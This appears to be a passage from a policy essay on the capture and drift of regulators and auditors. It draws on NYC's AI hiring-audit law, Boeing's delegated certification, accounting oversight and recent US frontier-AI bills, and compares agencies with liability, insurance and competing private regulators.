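*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that industry lobbying influenced the definition and helped keep age, disability and pregnancy out of the audits. This is some evidence of capture, but New York officials also had their own reason to avoid a broad definition. They had worried that an earlier proposal would cover every spreadsheet.

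The department also left much of the method to the auditors. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the rules do not specify how an auditor gets access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. The law also sets no limit on the difference between groups. An employer whose software selects half as many women as men can keep using it under Local Law 144, as long as it publishes the figures and notifies applicants. Because other laws against discrimination still apply, the employer has a reason not to publish the figures.

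### Eighteen audits among 391 employers

In late 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for the required documents as job applicants might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that the students found audits from 18 of 391 employers and notices to applicants from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had published an audit.

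The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law. Some may not have used such software, some may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition, and some may have put the audit where the students could not find it. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" because nobody outside the company can tell whether a missing audit is a violation. Most employers in their sample hire Cornell graduates, so the sample may not represent employers of less qualified workers.

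Some employers seem to have hidden unfavourable results. Auditors told researchers in a companion study that clients had paid for audits and then declined to publish them. They also said that many, perhaps most, tools on the market fail the federal 80% guideline, yet only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 80%. An employer that fails to publish risks city fines of $1,500 a day, or at most about $547,500 a year. A discrimination case could cost far more, so its lawyers could reasonably advise it not to publish.

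### What the published audits left out

Gerchick and colleagues spent more than a year looking for audits and found 116, in 44 reports published up to early November 2024. Auditors can use records of real applicants or, if there are too few, "test data". In at least one audit, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, and in another the test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate, so these results don't measure how the software treats people.

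Even audits that used data from real applicants could be uninformative. The rules let auditors pool data from several employers that use the same software, so an employer can publish an audit that contains little or no data about its own hiring. Readers usually could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that published the audit. The law requires a new audit every year, but the researchers could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

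Missing data was the most common problem. In 83% of the audits, the sex or ethnicity of some applicants was unknown, and auditors leave these applicants out of the calculation. Suppose software selects 500 of 1,000 men and 450 of 1,000 women, a ratio of 90%. Another 500 applicants have not given their sex. If all 500 were women and the software rejected them all, it would have selected 450 of 1,500 women, and the ratio would be 60%. Using this extreme assumption for each group in turn, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the published ratios could be below 80%. If the missing applicants resembled the known ones in sex and ethnicity, the figure was 28%. Neither figure shows that the software discriminated, but the audits cannot rule it out.

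One auditor nevertheless said whether each tool had "passed", even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool in any respect. However, about half of all the audits contained at least one ratio below 80%. This share is higher than the Cornell study might suggest because each audit contains many ratios, and only one has to be below 80% for the audit to be counted.

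The auditors are responsible for the random scores and the unjustified passes, but the pooling and the omission of applicants with missing data result mostly from the rules, which allow both.

### What the city missed

New York State's Comptroller audited the city department's enforcement of Local Law 144, New York City's AI hiring law, from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that he called the enforcement "ineffective". The department had received two complaints in two years. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* and other accounts of the audit say that 75% of the 12 test calls his staff made to the city's helpline went to the wrong place. The helpline told one caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

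Twelve calls are a small sample, but they show that violations could be common even when few people complain. According to the Comptroller's summary, reposted by 100percentbronx (2025), the department also had trouble finding violations when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor published an audit.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, in matters such as the quality of the audit, the auditor's independence, the data and the way the company had published the results. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, explain that the 32 came from lists of companies that had published audits. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the department read audits badly, but it says nothing about the larger number of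 employers that had published none. (Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, a consultancy that sells these audits.)

The department blamed limited resources for its reliance on complaints, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the city's technology office had experts who could have helped and the department hardly used them. The Comptroller also concluded that the department could investigate on its own initiative but rarely did, although Wright and colleagues had written that the law gave it no means of doing so. The audit, as Timko and Schmidt describe it, contains no evidence that employers had pressed the department to hold back.

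The department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to track complaints properly, consult the technology office and check whether employers renew their audits each year. But it would not investigate why complaints were so rare, set up a process for finding violations that doesn't depend on complaints, or fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) has since required a study of how such software affects employees.

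Better enforcement would probably have caught the random scores and many of the 17 potential violations. But employers could still legally avoid an audit by adjusting the weights, or keep using a tool after an audit found a large disparity.

### Boeing's engineers and the 737 MAX

Aviation regulators in the United States rely on checkers who are even closer to the firm. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few engineers to examine every part of a new airliner, so it has long let some of the manufacturer's employees approve designs on its behalf. The FAA used to appoint these employees individually, and they reported to FAA staff. A rule adopted in 2005 let companies such as Boeing select and manage them.

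Boeing's 737 MAX had software that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor. Boeing made the software more powerful during development, and the FAA engineers judging its safety did not fully understand the change. Faulty signals activated the software on a flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

A 2020 investigation by a House of Representatives committee cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the responding employees who did the FAA's work perceived undue pressure. These engineers depended on Boeing for their whole salary and their next promotion, whereas an outside auditor who loses a client may have others.

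Deception was a cause as well as delegation. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software, which was then left out of pilots' manuals. A firm could have hidden this information under any system of approval. Air travel had also become far safer during the decades in which the FAA delegated such work. Congress kept delegation in 2020, but required the FAA to approve each new delegate and made it illegal for a manufacturer's managers to interfere with the delegates' work.

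A rule that lets AI developers certify their own safety tests would give their staff the same conflict of interest that Boeing's engineers had when they reported to the FAA. The FAA could at least compare what those engineers told it with detailed engineering standards and a long record of accidents.

### Inspecting the people who audit accounts

American companies choose and pay the auditors of their accounts, but since 2002 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board has checked the auditors' work. Congress created the board, a nonprofit supervised by the SEC, after the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal. The board decides who may audit listed companies, and it can investigate and fine auditors. It inspects the largest audit firms every year and most others at least once every three years. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the SEC also wanted to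 make companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea.

The board's inspections re-check auditors' work, as the Gujarat reform did, but without random assignment, and they seem to help. Some foreign governments refused to let the board's inspectors in, so some foreign companies listed in the United States had auditors who faced inspection and others did not. Phillip Lamoreaux compared the two groups in 2016 and found that auditors who faced inspection were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Countries that kept inspectors out may have differed in other ways, but Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett found in 2020 that investors also reacted more strongly to companies' earnings figures once inspections had begun, as if they trusted the figures more.

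Public oversight of financial auditors in the United States has only partly succeeded. In 2023, two decades after the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board began work, its inspectors found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence for their opinion in 46% of the audits examined. In 2024 the figure was 39%. These rates overstate the problem in ordinary audits because inspectors look for risky ones. A poorly supported opinion can also still be correct.

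Inspectors can also become the weak point. The audit firm KPMG hired staff from the board and obtained confidential lists of its audits that the board planned to inspect, so that it could review the files first. It paid the SEC a $50 million penalty in 2019. The engineers' visits in Gujarat were useful partly because auditors did not know which plants would get one.

### Plans for auditing frontier developers

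California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly outside audits of the largest AI developers. Its successor, SB 53, only requires developers to describe how they use outside evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed current plan, and it proposes that private auditors check both what developers say about safety and how they work. Some of the contributors belong to organisations that evaluate or insure AI systems, such as METR, Apollo Research and the AI Underwriting Company. These contributors could gain from growing demand for audits, but they also know better than most outsiders what developers tend to withhold.

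Brundage and colleagues propose audits that cover the whole company, because a model can do harm before its release and a thief can steal it from a badly protected computer. They set out four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the second, auditors see more confidential information and examine risks across the company. Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach this level soon. At the highest, auditors could rule out any serious deception by the company, but nobody yet has the methods to do this.

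The plan is strong on access. Auditors would see the model's internals, training records, the allocation of computing power and minutes of safety decisions, and they could interview staff. To protect secrets, a few members of the team could read the most sensitive files on the company's premises. METR's recent work at Anthropic suggests that a developer will sometimes agree to such access, but without a law a company can refuse, or grant access one year and withdraw it the next. Auditors would also state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding would lapse if those conditions changed, so a company could not keep citing an audit of a model it had since altered.

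The plan's rules on independence address the problems seen in Gujarat and New York more directly than Local Law 144 does. Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties, and standard contracts would make it harder for a company to shop for a lenient auditor. People moving between auditing and industry would have to wait before starting the new job, but long waits would shrink an already small pool of experts.

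The weakest part is how auditors are paid. Brundage and colleagues say that researchers should urgently explore ways to make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit, but their main recommendations don't include a specific method. The need for independence is greater here than in Gujarat, where an auditor who lost one plant as a client could find many others. If an AI auditor has five clients that pay it equally and one leaves after a critical report, the auditor loses a fifth of its income, and the other four will know that the report was the reason.

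They also propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the accounting board. The nonprofit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. It could also collect the fees and assign the auditors, which would combine the accounting board's inspections with Gujarat's central pool. It would still need its own experts to repeat some of the tests, and the government would need people who could judge whether the standards were good.

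## Remedies and alternatives

Hiring people who can judge an auditor's standards would reduce drift caused by a lack of capacity. It would not help an agency whose head takes orders from a president opposed to the law, and it could increase capture if the new experts hoped to return to AI companies. Most remedies have side effects like this, so a legislature needs some idea of what is wrong with an agency before choosing a remedy.

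| Remedy | What it targets | Main cost | What it can worsen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better pay and hiring powers | Too few skilled staff | Higher budget | Turnover, if recruits plan a short stay |
| Stable funding from fees | Budget cuts as punishment | Higher costs for firms | Reliance on industry; weaker control by legislators |
| Cooling-off periods | Favours to future employers | Lost recruits | Lack of capacity |
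| Published reasons and data | Hidden leniency | Staff time | Fear of blame; firms' reluctance to share |
| Outside audits of the regulator | Failures that the files reveal | A second team of experts | Box-ticking |
| A role for public-interest groups | Capture by industry | Slower negotiations | Capture by the groups |
| Overlapping agencies | One agency's leniency | Duplicated work | Waiting for the other to act |
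| Deadlines | Delay | Less time for each decision | Wrongful approvals |
| Expiry dates | Outdated rules | Repeated renewals | Lobbying; loss of rules that work |
| Independence from the executive | Political orders | Less accountability | The agency's own bias |
| Limits on discretion | Abuse of power | Slower action | Forbearance |

### Money and staff

Better pay is a suitable remedy for an agency that has legal powers but too few people to use them. An extra $100,000 a year for each of 40 experts would close most of the gap between the top of the US federal scale and the salaries that developers advertise. This would cost $4 million a year, which is less than ten hours' revenue from a model that brings in $300 million a month. Developers can raise their offers too, so an agency will still lose people. The power to hire quickly may matter as much as the salary, because a good applicant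 will not wait six months for an answer.

Agencies funded by a yearly budget can lose money for enforcing a law as easily as for neglecting it. Funding them through industry fees, as the United States does with its bank supervisors, avoids this. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill on frontier models from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would let a new office in the Commerce Department charge large developers a fee. The fee could only cover the cost of registering them, so the office would need other money to read incident reports and license private inspectors. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts an "unprepared, underpowered office".

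Secure funding also removes one of the legislature's means of control, and it does not protect an agency from its own head. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve, without an annual vote in Congress. In February 2025 the bureau's acting director, whom President Trump had just appointed, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter.

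Cooling-off periods make officials wait before they join a company they have overseen. American law already bars a bank's senior examiner from working for that bank for a year. If an AI expert could earn $300,000 a year at a developer and had to sit out a year after three years of public service, the wait would cost her up to $100,000 for each year she served. The government could pay her during the wait, but it would be paying four years' salary for three years' work. The rule might not make enforcement tougher either. SEC lawyers who later joined defence firms had won harsher outcomes than their colleagues, so a mandatory wait could remove a reason to do well.

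### Letting outsiders look in

Requiring an agency to publish why it closed each case makes leniency easier to detect, for instance if managers keep overruling staff who want to impose a fine. But firms will volunteer less information if they expect it to be published, and officials who expect critics to read every decision will write longer justifications and make fewer decisions. Publishing after a delay, with trade secrets removed, avoids much of this harm but loses some of the benefit.

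Outside auditors can read what the agency does not publish. The Comptroller who reviewed New York City's enforcement of its hiring law found 17 potential violations where the department had found one. Such audits work best for tasks that a second reader can repeat. An auditor who asks whether officials were right to accept a developer's risk estimate faces the same technical uncertainty as they did, and may end up checking only whether they filled in the forms. The rival reviews of Silicon Valley Bank's collapse suggest that it also matters who orders the audit. The FRONTIER Act requires the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, to report every year on the private inspectors and their independence from the AI industry, but that report would not cover the office that licenses them.

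Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite went further in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), proposing that a public-interest group have the right to see everything the regulator sees, sit in on its negotiations with firms, and bring the same legal actions. Suppose leniency is worth $40 million to a developer and winning over an official costs $25 million in favours. The developer then gains $15 million by winning the official over. If a group could sue on the same facts, the developer would have to win over the group as well. At $25 million each, it would spend $50 million and lose $10 million.

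The group may, however, have its own interests, or may depend on donors who have a stake in AI companies. Ayres and Braithwaite would therefore let rival groups compete for the position. Developers would also be reluctant to discuss security weaknesses in front of campaigners, so the group's representatives would need something like a security clearance, and few groups have people who could both get one and follow the technical argument.

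### Second enforcers, deadlines and expiry dates

Overlapping agencies can correct each other, as federal examiners did when state examiners rated the same banks too leniently. The FRONTIER Act has a form of overlap, since state attorneys general could ask to receive developers' reports and could sue for up to $1 million per violation for each day it continued. California, for example, could still sue a developer that had won over the federal government.

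The bill weakens this protection by pausing a state's case whenever the US Attorney General sues over the same violations. The state's case resumes only if a court dismisses the federal one without a binding decision on the merits. A federal official who wanted to protect a developer could therefore file a case and settle it on lenient terms. Overlapping authority can also lead each enforcer to wait for another to act, as in Gailmard's model of legislators who could each pay for an investigation.

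The same bill gives the new office 180 days to write each of three sets of rules: what developers' safety frameworks must contain, how to license private inspectors, and which changes to a model or framework count as significant. The European standards bodies took about three years to finish their first AI standard. A newly staffed office would probably have to borrow from existing documents, most of which developers wrote, so a deadline meant to prevent delay could make the office more dependent on industry.

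Expiry dates make legislators reconsider a law once they know more, which is attractive when the technology changes every few months. They also make the law easier to end. Repealing a permanent federal law normally takes the House, the Senate and the president, but an expiring law ends if any one of them refuses to renew it. A company that opposes the law therefore has to persuade only one of the three.

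### Independence after *Trump v. Slaughter*

Congress used to shield some agencies from the White House by letting the president dismiss their heads only for a stated cause, such as neglect of duty. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court struck down this protection for the Federal Trade Commission by six votes to three. President Trump had dismissed commissioner Rebecca Slaughter because her service did not fit his administration's priorities. The majority held that anyone who exercises executive power must answer to the president, who must be free to remove them.

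According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), executive power includes making binding rules for private parties, deciding cases against them within the agency, and suing in the government's name. A federal AI commission that could grant licenses would do at least some of these things, so Congress probably could not protect the commissioners from dismissal.

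An AI agency could hardly use the exception for the Federal Reserve, which rests on the Federal Reserve's resemblance to the national banks of the early republic. On the same day that the Supreme Court allowed Trump to fire an FTC member, it ruled for a Federal Reserve governor whom he had also tried to remove. The Congressional Research Service describes that ruling as upholding the governors' protection from removal, while the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* calls it narrow and says it was based on the governor's chance to argue her case.

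A body that only investigates and reports may have a better chance of remaining independent of the president. The Supreme Court contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature", and left open which offices fall outside the president's control. Congress might therefore be able to create a testing institute whose director the president could not dismiss at will, and leave the decision to block a model to an official the president could dismiss. The public would at least learn what the tests had found. The institute probably could not compel a developer to hand over a model, since that begins to look like enforcement.

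For agencies that do enforce, the Congressional Research Service lists other options for Congress. It can require Senate approval for more officials, add procedural steps, or take powers back, though Justice Gorsuch noted that taking powers back might need enough votes to override a veto. It can also require a commission to have a minimum number of members present, or more than a bare majority of votes, before it acts. On a commission of five with three members from the president's party, a four-vote rule would let the other party's members block decisions. The president could dismiss them, but the remaining three would then be unable to act.

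Because these voting rules can only stop an agency from acting, they protect companies from a president who wants to punish them but don't help when a president wants the law ignored. This is a serious drawback for AI regulators, which already have strong reasons for forbearance.

The majority argued that shielding an agency from the president tends to increase Congress's power over it, and quoted a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, who is now a justice and dissented in this case. This differs from the usual objection to independence, which is that an official whom nobody can dismiss is accountable to nobody. Weingast and Moran's evidence that the FTC followed its Senate subcommittee gives the majority's claim some support. If the claim is right, the ruling has reduced Congress's power over such agencies, whose mandates Congress wrote. Policy could also swing more with each election, which in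 Stephenson's model leaves the typical voter worse off. The ruling does not limit how American states or the EU design their agencies.

### How much discretion the AI bills would leave

Even if Congress can't keep the president from directing an agency, it can limit what the agency may do. The FRONTIER Act sets these limits very differently from a draft that Anthropic has circulated to lawmakers and that Politico published on 16 October 2026.

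The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft bill both concern risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that presented an imminent risk of this kind. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary had to justify the order, and could then go to court. Under Anthropic's draft, the department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block anything (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026).

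| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's leaked draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a model | The Commerce Secretary | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks |
| When a court decides | After the order, if the developer objects | Before any order |
| Who checks developers | Private inspectors with a licence | Evaluators who register and certify themselves |
| Can the department set standards for them? | Yes | No |
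| State laws on frontier safety | Mostly overridden | Mostly overridden; states also lose the power to suspend a model over catastrophic risk |

The order of events matters because the evidence will usually be incomplete. Suppose a 90-day suspension costs $900 million and would prevent a catastrophe costing $20 billion. The suspension is worthwhile whenever the risk of catastrophe exceeds 0.9/20, or 4.5%. Neither text specifies how likely an "imminent" risk has to be. A judge who took it to mean more likely than not would refuse worthwhile suspensions whenever the risk was between 4.5% and 50%. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could act first on a preliminary judgement, but he could also use that power to impose 45 days of losses on a company he disliked before anyone tested his reasons.

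The June 2026 ban on Anthropic's models shows that the danger is real, since the department's letter gave hardly any explanation. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, accepts that the company is reacting to a capricious government, but thinks its draft bill protects the company at the public's expense. He points out that the court would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators. It would have to weigh the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, users and the public, but the draft does not tell it to weigh the harm of leaving the model on sale. He also thinks the draft handles company security and models that escape containment better than the FRONTIER Act does.

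TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that Anthropic defended the draft as "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". The company has promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws. Anthropic and the public share one interest, because a rule against arbitrary bans protects every developer. The FRONTIER Act provides this protection with less harm to safety by requiring a written finding and an expiry date and placing the burden of proof on the government.

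The FRONTIER Act also has a rigid threshold. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the new office could raise that number but not lower it. The office therefore could not extend coverage when better algorithms allowed dangerous models to be trained with fewer operations. The bill also leaves the emergency power with the Commerce Secretary, who must consult the head of the new office but does not need her agreement. The Secretary would also appoint the head, without Senate confirmation.

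Representative Ted Lieu's bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a model's shutdown in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). Lieu, who will chair the House Democratic caucus, wants it passed before the new Congress meets in January (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). In November, Representatives Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer released an outline for other AI safety legislation (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). By mid-September, House committees had approved 11 AI bills, but none had reached the floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

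### Whether bad regulators are a reason to have none

Opponents of AI regulation sometimes cite the failures of older agencies as a reason not to create new ones. This argument holds only if new agencies will drift from their mandates, regulation by agencies that drift does more harm than no regulation, and the alternatives to agencies drift less.

Hardly anyone denies that agencies drift to some extent, but the argument depends on the drift being large, and the evidence for that is mixed. The Federal Reserve failed to restrain Silicon Valley Bank, yet banks that received more of its attention were safer on average. Supervisory failures are also easier to notice than successes, because Congress holds hearings when a bank fails. But most AI regulators have fewer staff and much poorer measurements than bank supervisors, so their drift could well be worse.

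Drifting regulation has sometimes been worse than none. The Civil Aeronautics Board kept new airlines out of the American market for decades. Starting in 1978, Congress phased out the board's control over routes and fares, then closed it. Inflation-adjusted fares fell, though they had been falling before. The case for abolition was strong where an agency mainly restricted competition, but it was not seen as a reason to end safety inspections, and Congress kept the separate agency that regulates aircraft safety.

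Air pollution regulation, by contrast, suggests that an imperfect regulator can still bring benefits that exceed the costs of its rules. The EPA has missed deadlines and fought its overseers for most of its history. In 2011 it estimated that the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act would produce about $2 trillion in benefits in 2020 at a cost of $65 billion. The agency was evaluating its own programme, but even if it exaggerated the benefits tenfold, the true benefits would still be about three times the costs.

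Weak regulation is most likely to do net harm when it makes people less careful. An employer that sees "passed" on an audit based on incomplete data may stop looking for bias. If businesses rely on an agency's approval instead of doing their own checks before giving a model access to their computer systems, a careless approval could leave them worse off than no approval.

The premise that the alternatives drift less than regulators requires a comparison. In 1969, Harold Demsetz criticised economists who found a flaw in a real market and recommended government action as if the government would work perfectly. He called this the "nirvana" approach and wanted people to compare real institutions with each other. His criticism applies equally to people who find a flaw in a regulator and recommend an alternative as if it would work perfectly.

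Suppose AI would do $100 million of harm a year without regulation or lawsuits. A perfect agency would prevent $80 million of this at a cost of $30 million, for a gain of $50 million. The real agency prevents only $50 million at the same cost, for a gain of $20 million. Perfect courts would prevent $70 million at a cost of $10 million, for a gain of $60 million, but many victims never sue, so real courts prevent only $25 million at that cost, for a gain of $15 million. The useful comparison is between the real agency and real courts, which here slightly favors the agency but could favor the courts if the numbers were a little different. An opponent of regulation who compares the real agency with perfect courts will underrate regulation, and a supporter who compares a perfect agency with real courts will overrate it.

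### Liability

The oldest alternative is to let victims sue. Courts act after the harm, so they don't need to predict which models are dangerous. Lawyers can also force a company to hand over documents that a regulator might never have asked for. Judges who hear many kinds of cases are harder to capture than officials who meet the same developers every week.

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Steven Shavell, 1984) sets out when liability should work better than regulation. Liability has the advantage if firms know more about their risks than the regulator does, and if courts cost less to run than an agency. Regulation has the advantage if firms could not pay for all the harm they might cause, or would probably escape a lawsuit.

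Two points favour liability. Developers know more about their models than officials do, though neither knows the chance of a catastrophe. Lawsuits are also cheap to administer when accidents are rare, because most firms never go to court.

Liability is a much weaker remedy for the largest harms because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion of harm. The expected harm is $5 billion, but the developer's expected loss is only $500 million, so it would turn down a $1 billion safeguard that removed the risk entirely. Shareholders lose about the same amount whether the disaster costs ten times the company's value or a hundred times.

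Those who cause harm can easily escape a lawsuit when victims do not know what happened to them. In 1991, Russell Localio and colleagues compared hospital records in New York with malpractice claims and estimated that fewer than 2% of negligent injuries led to a claim. Patients at least know that they were in hospital, whereas a job applicant may never learn that software rejected her. The family of someone poisoned by a terrorist would have to prove that the attack would not have succeeded without a particular AI model.

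Courts also fall short of what the law is meant to achieve, probably by a wide margin when harms are hidden or enormous. They may do better than any agency when harms are visible and of ordinary size, such as those from a faulty accounting program. Shavell thought that society should often use both courts and agencies. Democrats are preparing bills on both company liability and independent testing, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026), which cites Reuters.

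### Insurance

Compulsory insurance would deal with part of the payment problem. An insurer that must pay for accidents has reason to inspect its customers and charge careless ones more, so it acts as a sort of regulator with its own money at risk.

Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White found good evidence in 2011 that private insurers can prevent accidents better than a public fund. Owners of underground fuel tanks in the United States must show that they can pay for leaks. Many states ran funds that covered the clean-up and charged owners about the same whether their tanks were new or rusting. When Michigan ended its fund and owners had to buy private insurance, leaks fell by more than 20%, or over 3,000 in eight years, because insurers gave owners a reason to replace old tanks.

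But fuel tanks are close to an ideal case, because there are hundreds of thousands of them, they leak often, and their age and material predict which will leak next. Insurers of frontier models have no record of catastrophes to use in setting prices. Their losses could also arrive all at once, since thousands of businesses may depend on one model with the same flaw. Some insurers have responded by leaving the market. New standard wording let American insurers exclude generative AI from ordinary business liability policies from January 2026.

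An insurer also cares about its own payments, which stop at the policy's limit. If a policy covers $1 billion, the insurer has no more reason to prevent a $500 billion disaster than a $1 billion one. Legislators could require more coverage, but no insurer could offer enough for the worst cases unless the government agreed to pay losses above some level. Officials would then have to judge the risk themselves.

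### Private regulators that compete

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that the government set the required results, such as a maximum rate of some kind of accident, and leave most of the regulatory work to private firms. It would license firms that could show their methods achieved those results. Every developer would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator, but could choose which one. Competition should then reward the regulator that achieved the required safety at the lowest cost, and private regulators could pay engineers market salaries.

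The FRONTIER Act contains much of this design. It would require developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years to hire a licensed "independent verification organization". Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the bill for licensing such bodies instead of writing detailed technical standards into law, because the bodies can change their methods as models change. Anthropic's draft keeps the private evaluators but drops the licence, which in Clark's own proposal ties competition to the public's goals. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, whom Hashim quotes, expects evaluators under that draft to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits".

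Credit ratings show how this can happen. Companies that issue bonds choose and pay the agencies that rate them, and for decades Moody's and Standard & Poor's had most of the business. Then a third agency, Fitch, grew quickly, though faster in some industries than in others. *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn, 2011) uses this difference and finds that where Fitch gained more of the market, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings became worse at predicting which companies would default.

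Kee-Hong Bae, Jun-Koo Kang and Jin Wang disputed the cause in 2015. They argued that Fitch may have grown most in industries that differed in other ways, and once they allowed for this, they found no link between its market share and the level of ratings. Han Xia found in 2014 that Standard & Poor's ratings of a company became more accurate after Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors instead of issuers, began rating the same company. These studies suggest that the effect of competition depends on whether raters compete for business from issuers or investors. Developers would choose and pay the private regulators under Hadfield and Clark's plan and both American bills, so those regulators would be more like Fitch than Egan-Jones.

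Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to withdraw the licence of a private regulator that is lenient with its clients. Under the FRONTIER Act, an inspector must lose its licence if models it has verified fail to keep catastrophic risk acceptably low, unless it had warned of the problem and the developer ignored the warning. Default rates exposed lenient credit ratings within a few years, but catastrophes are too rare to expose lenient inspectors that quickly. An inspector that verified ten models, each with a 0.5% chance a year of causing a catastrophe, would have a 78% chance of seeing none in five years.

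The threat of lawsuits would do little to replace the missing evidence. Under the bill, victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed inspector only for death or serious injury, and only with clear and convincing proof of wilful misconduct. This protects careless inspectors as well as honest ones, who might otherwise refuse the work.

The bill allows the government to order a second assessment at any time to check the first. This is similar to the repeat measurements in Gujarat and is probably the best protection against a lenient inspector. To use this power well, officials would have to know which assessments to doubt and understand the answers, so the agency would need fewer experts with private regulators but would still need some.
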